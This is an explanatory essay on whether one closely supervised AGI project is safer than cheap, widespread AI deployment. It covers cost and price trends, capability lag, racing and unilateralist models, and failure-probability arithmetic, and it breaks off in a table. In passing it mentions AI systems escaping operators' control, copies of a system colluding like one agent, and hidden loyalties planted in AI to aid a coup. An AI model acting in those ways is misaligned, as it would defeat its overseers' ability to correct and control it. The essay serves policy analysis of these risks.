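# Is one large, carefully managed AI project safer than cheap, widespread deployment?

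## The two paths and how to compare them

Advanced artificial intelligence could develop along two broad paths. In the first, a single national or international project with a very large budget and close supervision develops and controls all of the most advanced AI in its territory. In the second, usually called wide deployment, many people and organisations can run or rent advanced AI cheaply. Researchers and AI companies disagree about which path is safer, and the disagreement matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Nobody can test the comparison by experiment, so the evidence comes from cost measurements, mathematical models, argument, history, politics and the record of existing systems.

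A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A trained model is made up of learned numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and may sell access to the model over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so that anyone may download, run and alter the model.

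### Developers and users

The two paths differ in two separate ways: how many organisations develop the most advanced AI, and how many people can use it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) makes this distinction in examining what AI companies meant by "democratising" the technology. Some companies meant that more people should use AI and others that more people should help to build it, and the two aims sometimes conflict. Either number can be large or small whatever the other is, so there are four combinations.

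| | Few can use it | Many can use it |
|---|---|---|
| **One developer** | A government project that keeps its system for defence | An international project that sells cheap access |
| **Several developers** | Companies that each admit only selected users | Companies that sell access to all comers or publish weights |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues for one developer and few users in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a start-up cannot withstand determined foreign espionage or provide a sane chain of command. He also argues that the government will have to manage the safety problems of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and use it against extreme threats.

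One developer can also serve almost everybody. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a body with a monopoly on developing AGI, modelled on Intelsat. Governments founded Intelsat to establish and own a global satellite system, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts. Member countries of the AGI project would ban frontier training outside it. Countries that stayed out but agreed not to train frontier models would still get cheap, restricted access to the project's AI, which their businesses could rent.

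Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) outlines a variant in which the project does only the first, largest stage of training and the safety tests, then shares models close to its best with private companies, which adapt them and sell access. The main objection to relying on this, which Forethought also raises, is that a monopolist sells access as a matter of policy and can stop, whereas competing companies would lose customers if they stopped.

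Meta tried the combination of several developers and few users in 2023. It was one of many companies building language models, and it gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to academic researchers and others it approved case by case. A week later, the weights had leaked and anyone could download them. Seger and colleagues also describe a Google Research technique for imitating an artist's style. Google withheld the code for fear of abuse, but one person reproduced the technique in 11 days and published the result. Neither was guarded as closely as a national project would be, but both cases show how quickly a few users can become many when copying is easy.

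Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposes a version of the last combination in *The Gentle Singularity*. He would first solve the alignment problem, which means guaranteeing that AI systems act towards what people really want over the long term, and then make superintelligence "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Altman does not argue for distributing systems before they have been made safe, so a critic who doubts that developers will finish the first step before they begin the second is not objecting to the plan as written.

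"Many can use it" also covers different arrangements. Between a secret model and a fully public one, Seger and colleagues place gated access, access through the developer's own servers, and downloads with some components withheld. The main difference is between renting and downloading. A developer who rents out a model can watch for abuse, fix a fault for every customer at once, and close an account. Once people have the weights, the developer can do none of this, and those people can retrain the model, which makes them developers of a kind. People also don't always need to use a model to benefit from what it produces. In Seger and colleagues' example, only approved users could run a drug-discovery system that others might use to design toxins, but the medicines would go to anyone who needed them.

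### The cost of creating a model and the cost of running it

How widely a model spreads depends partly on whether its development cost or its running cost is large. Development cost is the one-time expense of the research and training that create the model. Running cost is the expense of operating one copy or having it do one task. If development costs *D* and each copy costs *r* a year to run, then *n* copies cost *D* + *nr* in the first year, or *D*/*n* + *r* each.

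Suppose, for illustration, that *D* is $10 billion and *r* is $10,000. A developer who runs a single copy pays slightly more than $10 billion for it. With a million copies, the average cost falls to $20,000 each, and with ten million it falls to $11,000. Each new customer lowers the average cost, so the company with the most customers can undercut the rest. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares this with the software business and observes that such economics tend to leave only a few companies. A model that is expensive to create and cheap to copy therefore tends to lead to few developers and many users, unless the developer or the state restricts it.

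It also arrives all at once, because when training ends, the developer can run copies of a frontier model on the vast number of chips used to train it. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, of "millions" of simultaneous copies.

Now raise *r* a hundredfold, to $1 million, and leave *D* alone. This is roughly the situation that Ord examines, in which developers improve performance mainly by letting a model compute for longer on each task. The chips that supported a million copies now support ten thousand, and the new model can take on only 1 per cent as many tasks on its first day. The first systems to match people might even cost more than the people. Safety researchers could then study them, and governments could see them demonstrated, before they changed the economy. (Forethought's proposal for an international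 project would not count such a system as AGI at all, because its definition requires AI to do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than humans.)

Theft also saves proportionally less when a model is expensive to run, because a thief who takes the weights saves *D* but still has to pay *r*. For someone who wants a million copies for a year, stealing the weights halves the bill on the cheap-to-run figures but cuts it by only about 1 per cent on the expensive-to-run figures. Ord similarly argues that open-weight models would matter somewhat less, for good and for ill, if they were expensive to run.

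His exception is serious, because high running costs limit mass use much more than they limit a determined attacker with one narrow aim. A person who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon may need only a few answers, and at $1 million a year a single copy is within reach of people who could never spend $10 billion. Heavy computing on a few tasks could also make older or smaller models capable enough. In the earlier version of his analysis, Ord estimates that a model might match one trained with a thousand times more computing power if its user used ten thousand times the usual computing power to run it, but he adds that many current techniques stop improving well before that.

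High running costs need not last, either. Developers can use long, expensive computations to produce training data for a new model that gives similar answers cheaply. This moves the expense back into development, and the new model is again cheap to copy.

### Bergal's vulnerable world

The sharpest early statement of the danger in dispersal is a short post that Asya Bergal wrote for the research group AI Impacts. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, describes a future in which a very large number of people can build dangerous AGI before anyone can build a safe one. She considers it especially likely under these conditions:

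- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
- Progress depends on software and ideas more than on computing power.
- The computing power that individuals can buy grows quickly, and unsafe AGI turns out to be the more straightforward extension of existing techniques.
- Organisations cannot keep software secret for long, because their security is poor or because others will go as far as extortion to get it. Nobody then builds up much of a lead.

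She adds a related case in which someone builds safe AGI first, but it cannot protect the world from the unsafe systems that soon follow.

Bergal was extrapolating from machine learning in 2020, when large organisations made most of the advances, small teams soon reproduced them with far fewer resources, and a culture of open publication spread the methods. She was unsure whether the scenario was distinct enough to deserve separate attention, and suggested heavy investment in security and secrecy as a possible remedy.

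Later evidence supports part of Bergal's picture. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update from a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. But frontier training requires so many chips that few individuals can build such a model from scratch, which counts against her second condition. They can download a model that a rich company built and alter it, so copying is now the more likely route to the world she describes. Her argument also has limited bearing on rented access, because a hundred million people could use a closed model without any of them gaining the ability to build AGI.

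On the forum LessWrong, one reader of Bergal's post objected to its sequence of events, arguing that a few people will be able to build AGI before many can, that one of them probably will, and that things will then quickly become much better or much worse. The reader allowed that this might not happen if plenty of powerful hardware were already in private hands when someone found the method, or if a ban held back the first builders for a while. Another commenter replied that builders might be cautious enough that a hundred of them could gain the ability before one produced an unaligned AGI.

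In a further reply, a commenter questioned whether the first AGI would dominate at all. Assuming gradual progress, the commenter imagined three tiers of AI in use at the same time: one giant project whose system costs $10 billion to deploy, after perhaps $100 billion of research and development; 100 slightly weaker systems at $100 million each; and a million systems, slightly weaker again, at $10,000 a copy.

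| Tier | Number of systems | Deployment cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Middle | 100 | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Bottom | 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $10 billion |

Each tier receives the same amount of money, so the two lower tiers together receive twice as much as the top one. The commenter concluded that the many lesser systems would together be more powerful than the most impressive one. If so, a project that supervised only the top system would cover only a third of the spending.

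The figures are illustrative, and inferring power from money assumes that the top system is only "slightly" better than the others. If it can do something the others cannot do at all, such as break into a well-defended network, even a million attempts by the others will fail. The lower tiers also belong to many owners with different aims. Another participant in the discussion of Bergal's post suspected that advanced systems, especially copies of the same system, would cooperate so well that they would act like a single agent. The replies were that customers will not pay for a system that serves purposes other than their own, and that developers can set two copies of a program against each other, as they already do when they train a system by having it play itself.

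The commenter who proposed the tiers also said they would disappear if the best system were cheap to run once it existed, because nobody would have much reason to settle for a weaker one. At $10,000 a copy, the $10 billion that deployed one top system in the example would pay for a million copies. It would then matter whether the developer used the copies alone and in secret, or sold access to customers who adapted the system to their own work. Prices for a given level of AI performance have fallen fast, so this qualification is at least as important as the example.

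### Harms and yardsticks

People who call one path "safer" often have different harms in mind. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot correct. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes loss of control as a malfunction, and cyberattacks and biological weapons as malicious use. It has no chapter on power concentration, in which a small group gains lasting dominance through its control of AI. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people best placed to attempt this. They might command an AI workforce loyal to them alone, plant hidden loyalties in systems that others trust, or keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves.

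The numbers of developers and users affect each harm differently. Misuse grows mainly with the number of users. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, which summarises expert findings, notes that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when the model is open-weight. Loss of control depends mainly on the number of developers, since one careless organisation may be enough to cause it, but the number of users also matters. Altman warns that a small misalignment does a great deal of damage when hundreds of millions of people rely on the system. Power concentration is worst with one developer and few users, and selling access reduces it only while the developer continues to offer that access.

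We can compare the two paths on three measures. The first is room for safety work, meaning the time and freedom developers have to test a system, repair it and, if need be, stop. Racing reduces that room because developers who fear a rival will get there first give up caution for speed. Forethought wants a monopoly on AGI largely to gain more time, and considers even a pause of a few months potentially very valuable. However, a national project would remove only domestic rivals, and foreign ones might speed up in response. Wide deployment instead gives safety researchers evidence from use. Developers see faults and abuses that they would not have found in their own tests, and they can release stronger versions in stages as they learn.

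Spread of risk concerns where failures would occur and how far their effects would reach. A single project has fewer places to guard, but it is a more tempting target for thieves, and there may be no equally capable system outside it to expose or contain a mistake. With wide deployment, mistakes happen in more places. Most may be small and correctable, but a few, such as releasing weights that turn out to be dangerous, cannot be undone.

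The last criterion is political feasibility, which Forethought puts first among its requirements for an international project. A single project requires rival companies to give up training frontier models and to keep to that agreement even when they would gain by breaking it. An international monopoly also requires this of rival governments. Wide deployment requires less initial agreement, but it lasts only while governments are willing to leave powerful systems in private hands.

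## How quickly an expensive capability becomes cheap

A single project can keep a capability to itself only until others can afford to reproduce it or find another way to get it. Estimates of how fast the price of AI is falling range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, mainly because researchers measured different things over different periods.

### Falling prices

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, collected models' token prices and their scores on six benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI performance. For each level of performance, it fitted a trend to the prices of the models that reached that level more cheaply than any earlier model. The price of a given level fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50.

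GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of early 2023, cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, beat GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions at 12 cents per million tokens, about 1/300 of GPT-4's price.

Some of Epoch AI's trends may rest on as few as four prices. The median rate of price decline rises to 200x a year if the data start in January 2024, but Epoch AI is unsure whether the fastest declines will last. It also left out reasoning models, which can be cheap per token but expensive to use because they write out long reasoning before they answer.

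*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, avoids this problem by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a whole benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell about 5x a year on the same science questions (90 per cent confidence interval 2.4x to 11.5x) and about 12x a year on competition mathematics (5.3x to 26x). These intervals are wide, and the one for a software engineering test, based on only 13 usable prices, includes the possibility that the price did not fall.

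The rate also varied with the level of performance. On the science questions, prices fell 31x a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7x in the lowest. The most advanced capabilities, which a single project would most want to keep, fell in price fastest.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall, of about 40 per cent a year in the price per token from January 2025 to July 2026 (95 per cent interval 10 to 59 per cent). Zhu estimated each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks, then compared posted prices across the whole market at equal capability. All of the fall came from better models going on sale at about the price of the models they surpassed. It came in jumps, with half of it in February and September 2025 and none between January and July 2026.

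Zhu's estimate ranges from about 29 to 59 per cent a year, depending on two debatable choices: how to treat measurement error, and whether to exclude six benchmarks whose questions some models may have seen in training. The data are list prices, so they miss any discounts. In the first version of the paper, in August 2026, Zhu also claimed that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, but has since withdrawn that claim because the token counts behind it came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026.

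In September, Epoch AI (2026) estimated that the price of AI was falling 13x a year. The estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach each level of performance, using any model and any amount of computing. Zhu's data on completed tasks cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest, too few to test the estimate.

Studies of the cheapest route are more relevant than averages to a project trying to keep its lead, because an imitator needs only one cheap method. They suggest that costs fall by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 a year for recent systems. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, and found that its price per token fell only 37 or 57 per cent a year, depending on the level. The fall can slow down, so none of these rates is guaranteed to continue.

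### Why the newest models cost more

The best available performance became more expensive even as a given level of performance became cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both trends can occur together because the cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens used. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better result takes a hundred times as many, that result costs ten times as much as the old one did.

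Prices vary widely between AI models in late 2026. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a 2026 benchmark of long computing tasks for AI agents, the cost per solved task, including failed attempts, ranges from $19 for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 to $838 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. However, the cost figures imply that Astra solved nearly half of the tasks and Hunyuan about a fifth. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that analyse data, reports that a basic run costs $8.46 on Astra and at most 5.5 cents on GLM, a Chinese model.

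Customers have kept buying expensive models. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had fallen more than 90 per cent since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025.

It is less clear how much of AI's progress depends on this extra spending. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that performance improved only about half as fast when they held the cost of the test constant. The difference was much smaller in mathematics and software engineering, where the best models improved 12 to 14 per cent faster than the cost-adjusted trend. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that progress at a fixed cost is just as fast. It looked at the longest tasks that AI systems can complete within a set fraction of what a person would cost, and found that long tasks are not expensive when the systems succeed at them. But it concedes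 that systems probably succeed mostly on the long tasks that happen to be cheap.

Total spending in tests of AI models is a poor measure of what their performance costs. Ord, who examined whether AI agents cost more per hour of work as they improve, points out that testers sometimes spent barely enough to reach a model's best performance and sometimes many times more than necessary.

Performance that was recently the best available becomes cheap partly because developers spend more on development. To make a model cheaper to run, they can train a small one for longer than usual or use a larger one to teach it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more computing to train a model can cut the computing needed to run it by a factor of ten. A cheap model may therefore have been expensive to create, and people who can afford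 to use it could not necessarily have built it.

### From $10 billion to $10,000

In the example of three tiers of AI, the top system cost $10 billion to deploy and the bottom ones cost $10,000 each, a ratio of one million. The number of years it takes for the price to fall from $10 billion to $10,000 is the logarithm of that ratio divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the price falls each year. The table also shows the time needed to reach $100 million, which many governments and large companies could pay.

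| Yearly fall in price | Years to reach $100 million | Years to reach $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| 10x | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 13x | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| 50x | 1.2 | 3.5 |

A project with no close rivals would therefore probably have a year or two, perhaps three, before others could afford the same capability. The capability would take several more years to reach individuals, so the project would have much more time if the threat came only from amateurs than if it came from a foreign government.

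The calculation assumes a constant rate of decline, and a millionfold fall is far larger than any measured. In Epoch AI's data, the largest price fall for a single level of performance is about 860-fold, from $60 to 7 cents per million tokens over almost three years. The calculation also assumes that prices for much more capable systems will fall as chatbot prices have, and that prices follow costs.

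Prices can fall simply because sellers accept smaller profits. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, was selling for a fifth of its launch price by September, less than some Chinese open-weight models, according to remarks by OpenAI's finance chief that Fortune (2026) reported. A monopolist, with no rivals to undercut, would not have this reason to cut prices.

Gundlach and colleagues try to separate these causes. On the science questions, prices fell 5.3x a year across all models and 4.6x among open-weight models. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so sellers can't charge much above cost. The 4.6x fall is the product of about 1.4x from cheaper hardware and 3.2x from better algorithms. If a single project could keep its algorithms secret, and nobody outside made similar discoveries, only cheaper hardware would lower the price, and the fall from $10 billion to $10,000 would take about 39 years.

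No project could control ideas so completely, especially those of researchers in other countries. But algorithms matter more than chip prices in these figures, so a project that let its methods leak would lose most of the time it had before the capability became cheap. This supports Bergal's view that dangerous AI is more likely to become easy to build if organisations can't keep software secret.

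These are all running costs, but the cost of developing a model also falls, though the evidence for this is older and thinner. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that sorts images with 93 per cent accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. In these examples, the cost fell by a factor of three to four each year. At that rate, a $10 billion development cost would take 10 to 12 years to fall to $10,000.

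### Who gets a capability first

Pilz and colleagues use a simple model to work out what falling development costs do to the balance between rich and poor developers. A model's performance *p* depends on the money *i* that its developer spends on computing for training, so that *p* = *f*(*i*). As chips and algorithms improve, *f* rises, and the same money buys more. This has two results:

- **The access effect.** A given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more developers can reach it.
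- **The performance effect.** A given sum of money buys higher performance, so every developer's best model improves, including the richest developer's.

Suppose efficiency improves tenfold a year, and a national project always spends $10 billion on training, a company $100 million and an individual $10,000. The company can reproduce the project's original system after two years and the individual after six. But after two years the project's $10 billion buys training that would have cost $1 trillion at the start. So a capability can spread to almost everybody while the project stays ahead with newer systems.

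In practice the richest developers have also raised their spending faster than others, which widens their lead, and they don't publish all their discoveries. Pilz and colleagues conclude that these developers will usually reach dangerous capabilities first, and that supervising them can address the most severe risks for a time.

That time is useful mainly for preparing defences. The leader can use its better model to search for weaknesses in software and repair them before others can exploit them with weaker models. But staying ahead helps very little if an attack is much easier than the defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable system for predicting the structure of proteins, which might still fail to find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a weaker system.

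A lead is also worth less once further improvement stops mattering. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing from building a better program, and everybody else catches up. Some dangerous abilities may never require a rich developer. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-3. A single project with a monopoly on the largest models would not control systems like AlphaFold.

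### When running costs are high

Pilz and colleagues focus on training. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord considers the possibility that running costs will matter more. If they do, he argues, the developer of the first human-level system would have fewer copies of it, and stolen weights would be less useful. He adds that high running costs would undermine the common regulatory method of singling out powerful models by the amount of computing used to train them. If a user can make a model much more capable by letting it compute for longer, the size of the training run is no longer a reliable guide to what the model can do.

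If a single project depends on a ban on large training runs elsewhere, inspectors might find every forbidden run and still miss a smaller model whose owner can afford to run it for a long time. Ord also expects less need for enormous data centres in one place, because developers can run a model across many sites. That would make its use harder to monitor.

The effects are less predictable if developers use long computations internally to train new models that are cheap to run. Repeating this process many times might produce rapid self-improvement in private.

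In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that when a model can already do a task with enough computing, paying to run it longer often seems more efficient than paying for more reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. But it thinks the evidence on how reinforcement learning scales is thin, and that developers have probably made the training much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models. High running costs may well give governments some warning of a new capability, but they are a weak basis for a plan that needs the capability to stay expensive for years.

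### How others get a capability without paying the full price

Better algorithms spread even when developers try to keep them private. OpenAI published details of the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect such knowledge to spread through leaks, employees who change companies and researchers who make the same discovery independently. A national project could restrict publication and might restrict where its staff work next, but it could do little about independent discovery.

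Stealing the weights is faster than waiting for the price to fall, and competitors, governments and large terrorist groups might all attempt it. A successful thief would have the finished model, so the times in the table above would not apply, though the thief would still have to pay to run it.

A developer can also give away a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023 for both research and commercial use. Outside researchers could then study a model they could not have afforded to train. One open release is enough to end a monopoly on that level of capability, whatever other developers decide.

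Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is harder to prevent. A company sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The company needs no access to the weights and can ask the questions as a customer, or through many accounts under different names. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that rival developers had done this to its Claude models without permission. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making the accusation, and even if it is correct, it doesn't show how much of the rivals' progress came from Claude's answers.

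Distillation is a particular problem for a single project that sells access to everybody. Every customer receives answers that could train a competing model, and restrictions strict enough to prevent this would hinder ordinary use. A secret government project has few customers, so it avoids most of the danger but gives up most of the benefits of sharing. An imitator still needs computing power and a reasonably good model to start from, so distillation helps a well-funded company more than an individual.

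### The capability lag

The capability lag is the time between a capability's first appearance and its arrival in cheaper or open-weight models. Epoch AI put it at about four months in May 2026. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, estimated four to seven months for cyber tasks only. Both estimates are consistent with the International AI Safety Report's statement that open-weight models were less than a year behind.

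Falling prices alone can't explain lags this short. If costs fall 10x a year, they fall only about twofold in four months, and even at 50x a year they fall less than fourfold. A developer that catches up that quickly must already have had most of the money and skill required, or have learned from the leader's model. The short lag is therefore a result of having several rich developers, some of whom publish their weights, and isn't evidence that a capability costing $10 billion would reach ordinary people in four months.

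Some evidence suggests that the gap between closed and open-weight models has widened. Stanford's institute for AI research (Stanford HAI, 2026) found that the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 3.3 per cent in March 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. At the top of Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between two models' answers, a 3.3 per cent lead is about 50 points, which means voters would prefer the closed model about 57 per cent of the time. That lead is modest, and a difference in votes doesn't show how many months open-weight models would need to catch up.

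The size of the lead also depends on price. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that closed models scored highest on the science questions, but most of the best-value options at low and middle prices were open-weight models. People have to go to the developer for the most capable system, but they can often get last year's capability cheaply from a model that no developer controls.

A single project could lengthen the lag if it absorbed its domestic rivals and stopped them from publishing weights. If it had no close competitor anywhere, its lead might last the one to three years in the table before other large organisations could afford to match it. If a foreign developer were only four months behind and willing to publish its weights, the lead would last about four months.

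## What mathematical models say about one developer and many

A developer with a lead of only a few months has a reason to race. Several researchers have built mathematical models of how the number of developers affects the chance of disaster. The models mostly leave out users, so they are more relevant to loss of control than to misuse. Their inputs are largely guesses, but they show which assumptions favour a single developer and which favour several.

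### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model works as follows:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and the race ends.
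- The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is the teams' enmity. At *e* = 0 they don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

The maximum *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is usually enough to win if capabilities range from 0 to 0.5, but helps much less if they range from 0 to 4.

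Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is simplest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose that a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins, the cut has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

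*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. Enmity (*e*) and the number of teams (*n*) affect this chance only through their product. Ten teams with an enmity of 0.2 are as safe as two teams with an enmity of 1, so making rivals less hostile can reduce the risk as much as merging them.

The results change when teams know more about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risks. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the best team chooses *Δ*/*e*, again up to 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second-best team. At that level, the second-best team gains nothing by cutting safety to catch up.

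The table shows the chance of disaster, in per cent, that these formulas give for two examples, a fierce race (*μ* = 2, *e* = 1) and a mild one (*μ* = 4, *e* = 0.5).

| Race | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce | 2 | 0 | 33.3 | 41.7 |
| Fierce | 5 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| Fierce | 10 | 80.0 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Mild | 2 | 0 | 4.7 | 12.0 |
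| Mild | 5 | 0 | 4.0 | 26.5 |
| Mild | 10 | 20.0 | 33.9 | 44.0 |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but not always. In the mild race, up to eight teams take full precautions if they know nothing about capabilities. If each team knows its own capability, the risk falls to about 3 per cent with three or four teams, then rises as more join. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues still think that dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and that the best way to use this part of the model is to encourage groups to merge.

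They also found, to their surprise, that knowing about capabilities increases the danger. It is always safest for no team to know any team's capability, including its own. But when enmity and *μ* are both low, it can be safer for every team to know all the capabilities than for each to know only its own.

The model's assumptions almost guarantee that a single project comes out safest. A lone team has no rivals to beat, so it would choose complete safety and the risk would be zero. But the model also assumes that any team willing to go slowly knows how to make its AI safe, and if nobody knows how, a lone team can fail too.

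It also matters that the race has one winner, because the losers can't cause a second disaster or help contain the first. Other race models make different assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a disaster strikes only the team that ignored safety, which loses its gains. That assumption is reasonable for a company whose product fails, but poor for an AI that escapes everyone's control.

### When one failure is enough

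Suppose instead that every developer finishes its AI and any of them can cause a disaster. If each of *n* developers causes one with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used 1 per cent as an illustrative value of *p*. The total risk is then 1 per cent with one developer, 4.9 per cent with five and 63 per cent with a hundred.

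A single project with risk *q* is safer than *n* developers, each with an independent risk *p*, only if *q* is less than 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be safer than five developers with a 1 per cent risk each, the project must keep its own risk below 4.9 per cent, nearly five times the risk of any one developer. Five developers can match a project with a 1 per cent risk only if each keeps its own risk to about 0.2 per cent.

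The comparison is less simple if the number of developers also changes *p*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains one way this could happen. AI systems can help with safety research, but if developers race and replace each system twice as quickly, each system has half as long to help, so less safety work gets done before AI reaches any given level of capability. If racing raised each of five developers' risk from 1 to 3 per cent, their combined risk would be about 14 per cent.

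A single organisation can still take many risks. If one project trains 20 models and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 18 per cent. If five companies train two such models each, their combined risk is less than 10 per cent. A monopoly is therefore safer only if it makes fewer dangerous attempts or makes each attempt less dangerous.

The formula also applies to theft. In the debate over a single Western project, one participant supposed that a thief would have a 50 per cent chance of stealing from one central project. With three projects, the thief might have to divide the effort and have only a 33 per cent chance with each, but the chance of at least one success would still be 70 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the comparison assumes that every theft would be equally harmful, although a central project might have more worth stealing.

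### Well-meaning people who disagree

A disaster can happen even when everyone is careful and well-meaning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want to serve the common good and can each act alone, for example by publishing a dangerous discovery. Each person estimates the value of the action, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful and each person has a probability *p* of misjudging it, the chance that at least one of them acts is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *N* is the number of people. Here *p* is the chance of misjudgement, whereas in the break-even calculation it was the chance that a developer's AI causes a disaster.

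In one of their examples, the true value of the action is −1, and the errors in people's estimates of it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the action worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 per cent.

This description fits the decision to publish a model's weights well, because one company can release the kind of model that eleven others have judged too dangerous. It fits the decision to train a model less well, because each company trains a different system, and one may be safe while another is not.

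Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. One is for everybody to demand stronger evidence before acting alone, and the more people who could act, the stronger it should be. Another is to let one person decide for the group, chosen by any rule at all, even height. A third is a majority vote. In their example with five people, the chance of a harmful action is:

- 58 per cent if anyone may act alone;
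- 16 per cent if one person decides for everybody;
- 3 per cent if the majority decides.

A single decision-maker is much safer than five who can each act alone, but five who vote are safer still if their errors are independent. For AI, this supports making a single decision about a dangerous release more than it supports having a single developer. Several companies bound by a joint decision could do better than a monopoly whose leaders consult nobody.

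The same mathematics can also count against a single project. Bostrom and colleagues point out that any one member can block a plan that needs everyone's agreement. If an international project needed ten governments and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of joining, the chance of all ten joining would be only about 35 per cent.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the race model, objects that society often gains from individual mistakes. Entrepreneurs, for example, will probably fail, but everyone else has reason to encourage them (Armstrong 2016). This objection is good when the person who fails bears most of the loss, as an entrepreneur does, but weak when an action could harm everybody and nobody could undo it.

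Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar objection, that lone dissenters have sometimes succeeded. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The researchers answer that we may remember such successes better than the failures, and that people in the past were perhaps too deferential to authority, so a bias towards acting alone did some good.

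### Failures with a common cause

Developers hire from the same pool of researchers, use similar methods and sometimes train their models on one another's outputs, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. The table below gives the total risk, in per cent, for different causes of failure. Each developer's own risk is 1 per cent in every case.

| Cause of each developer's 1 per cent risk | One developer | Five | A hundred |
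|---|---|---|---|
| Separate flaws | 1.0 | 4.9 | 63.4 |
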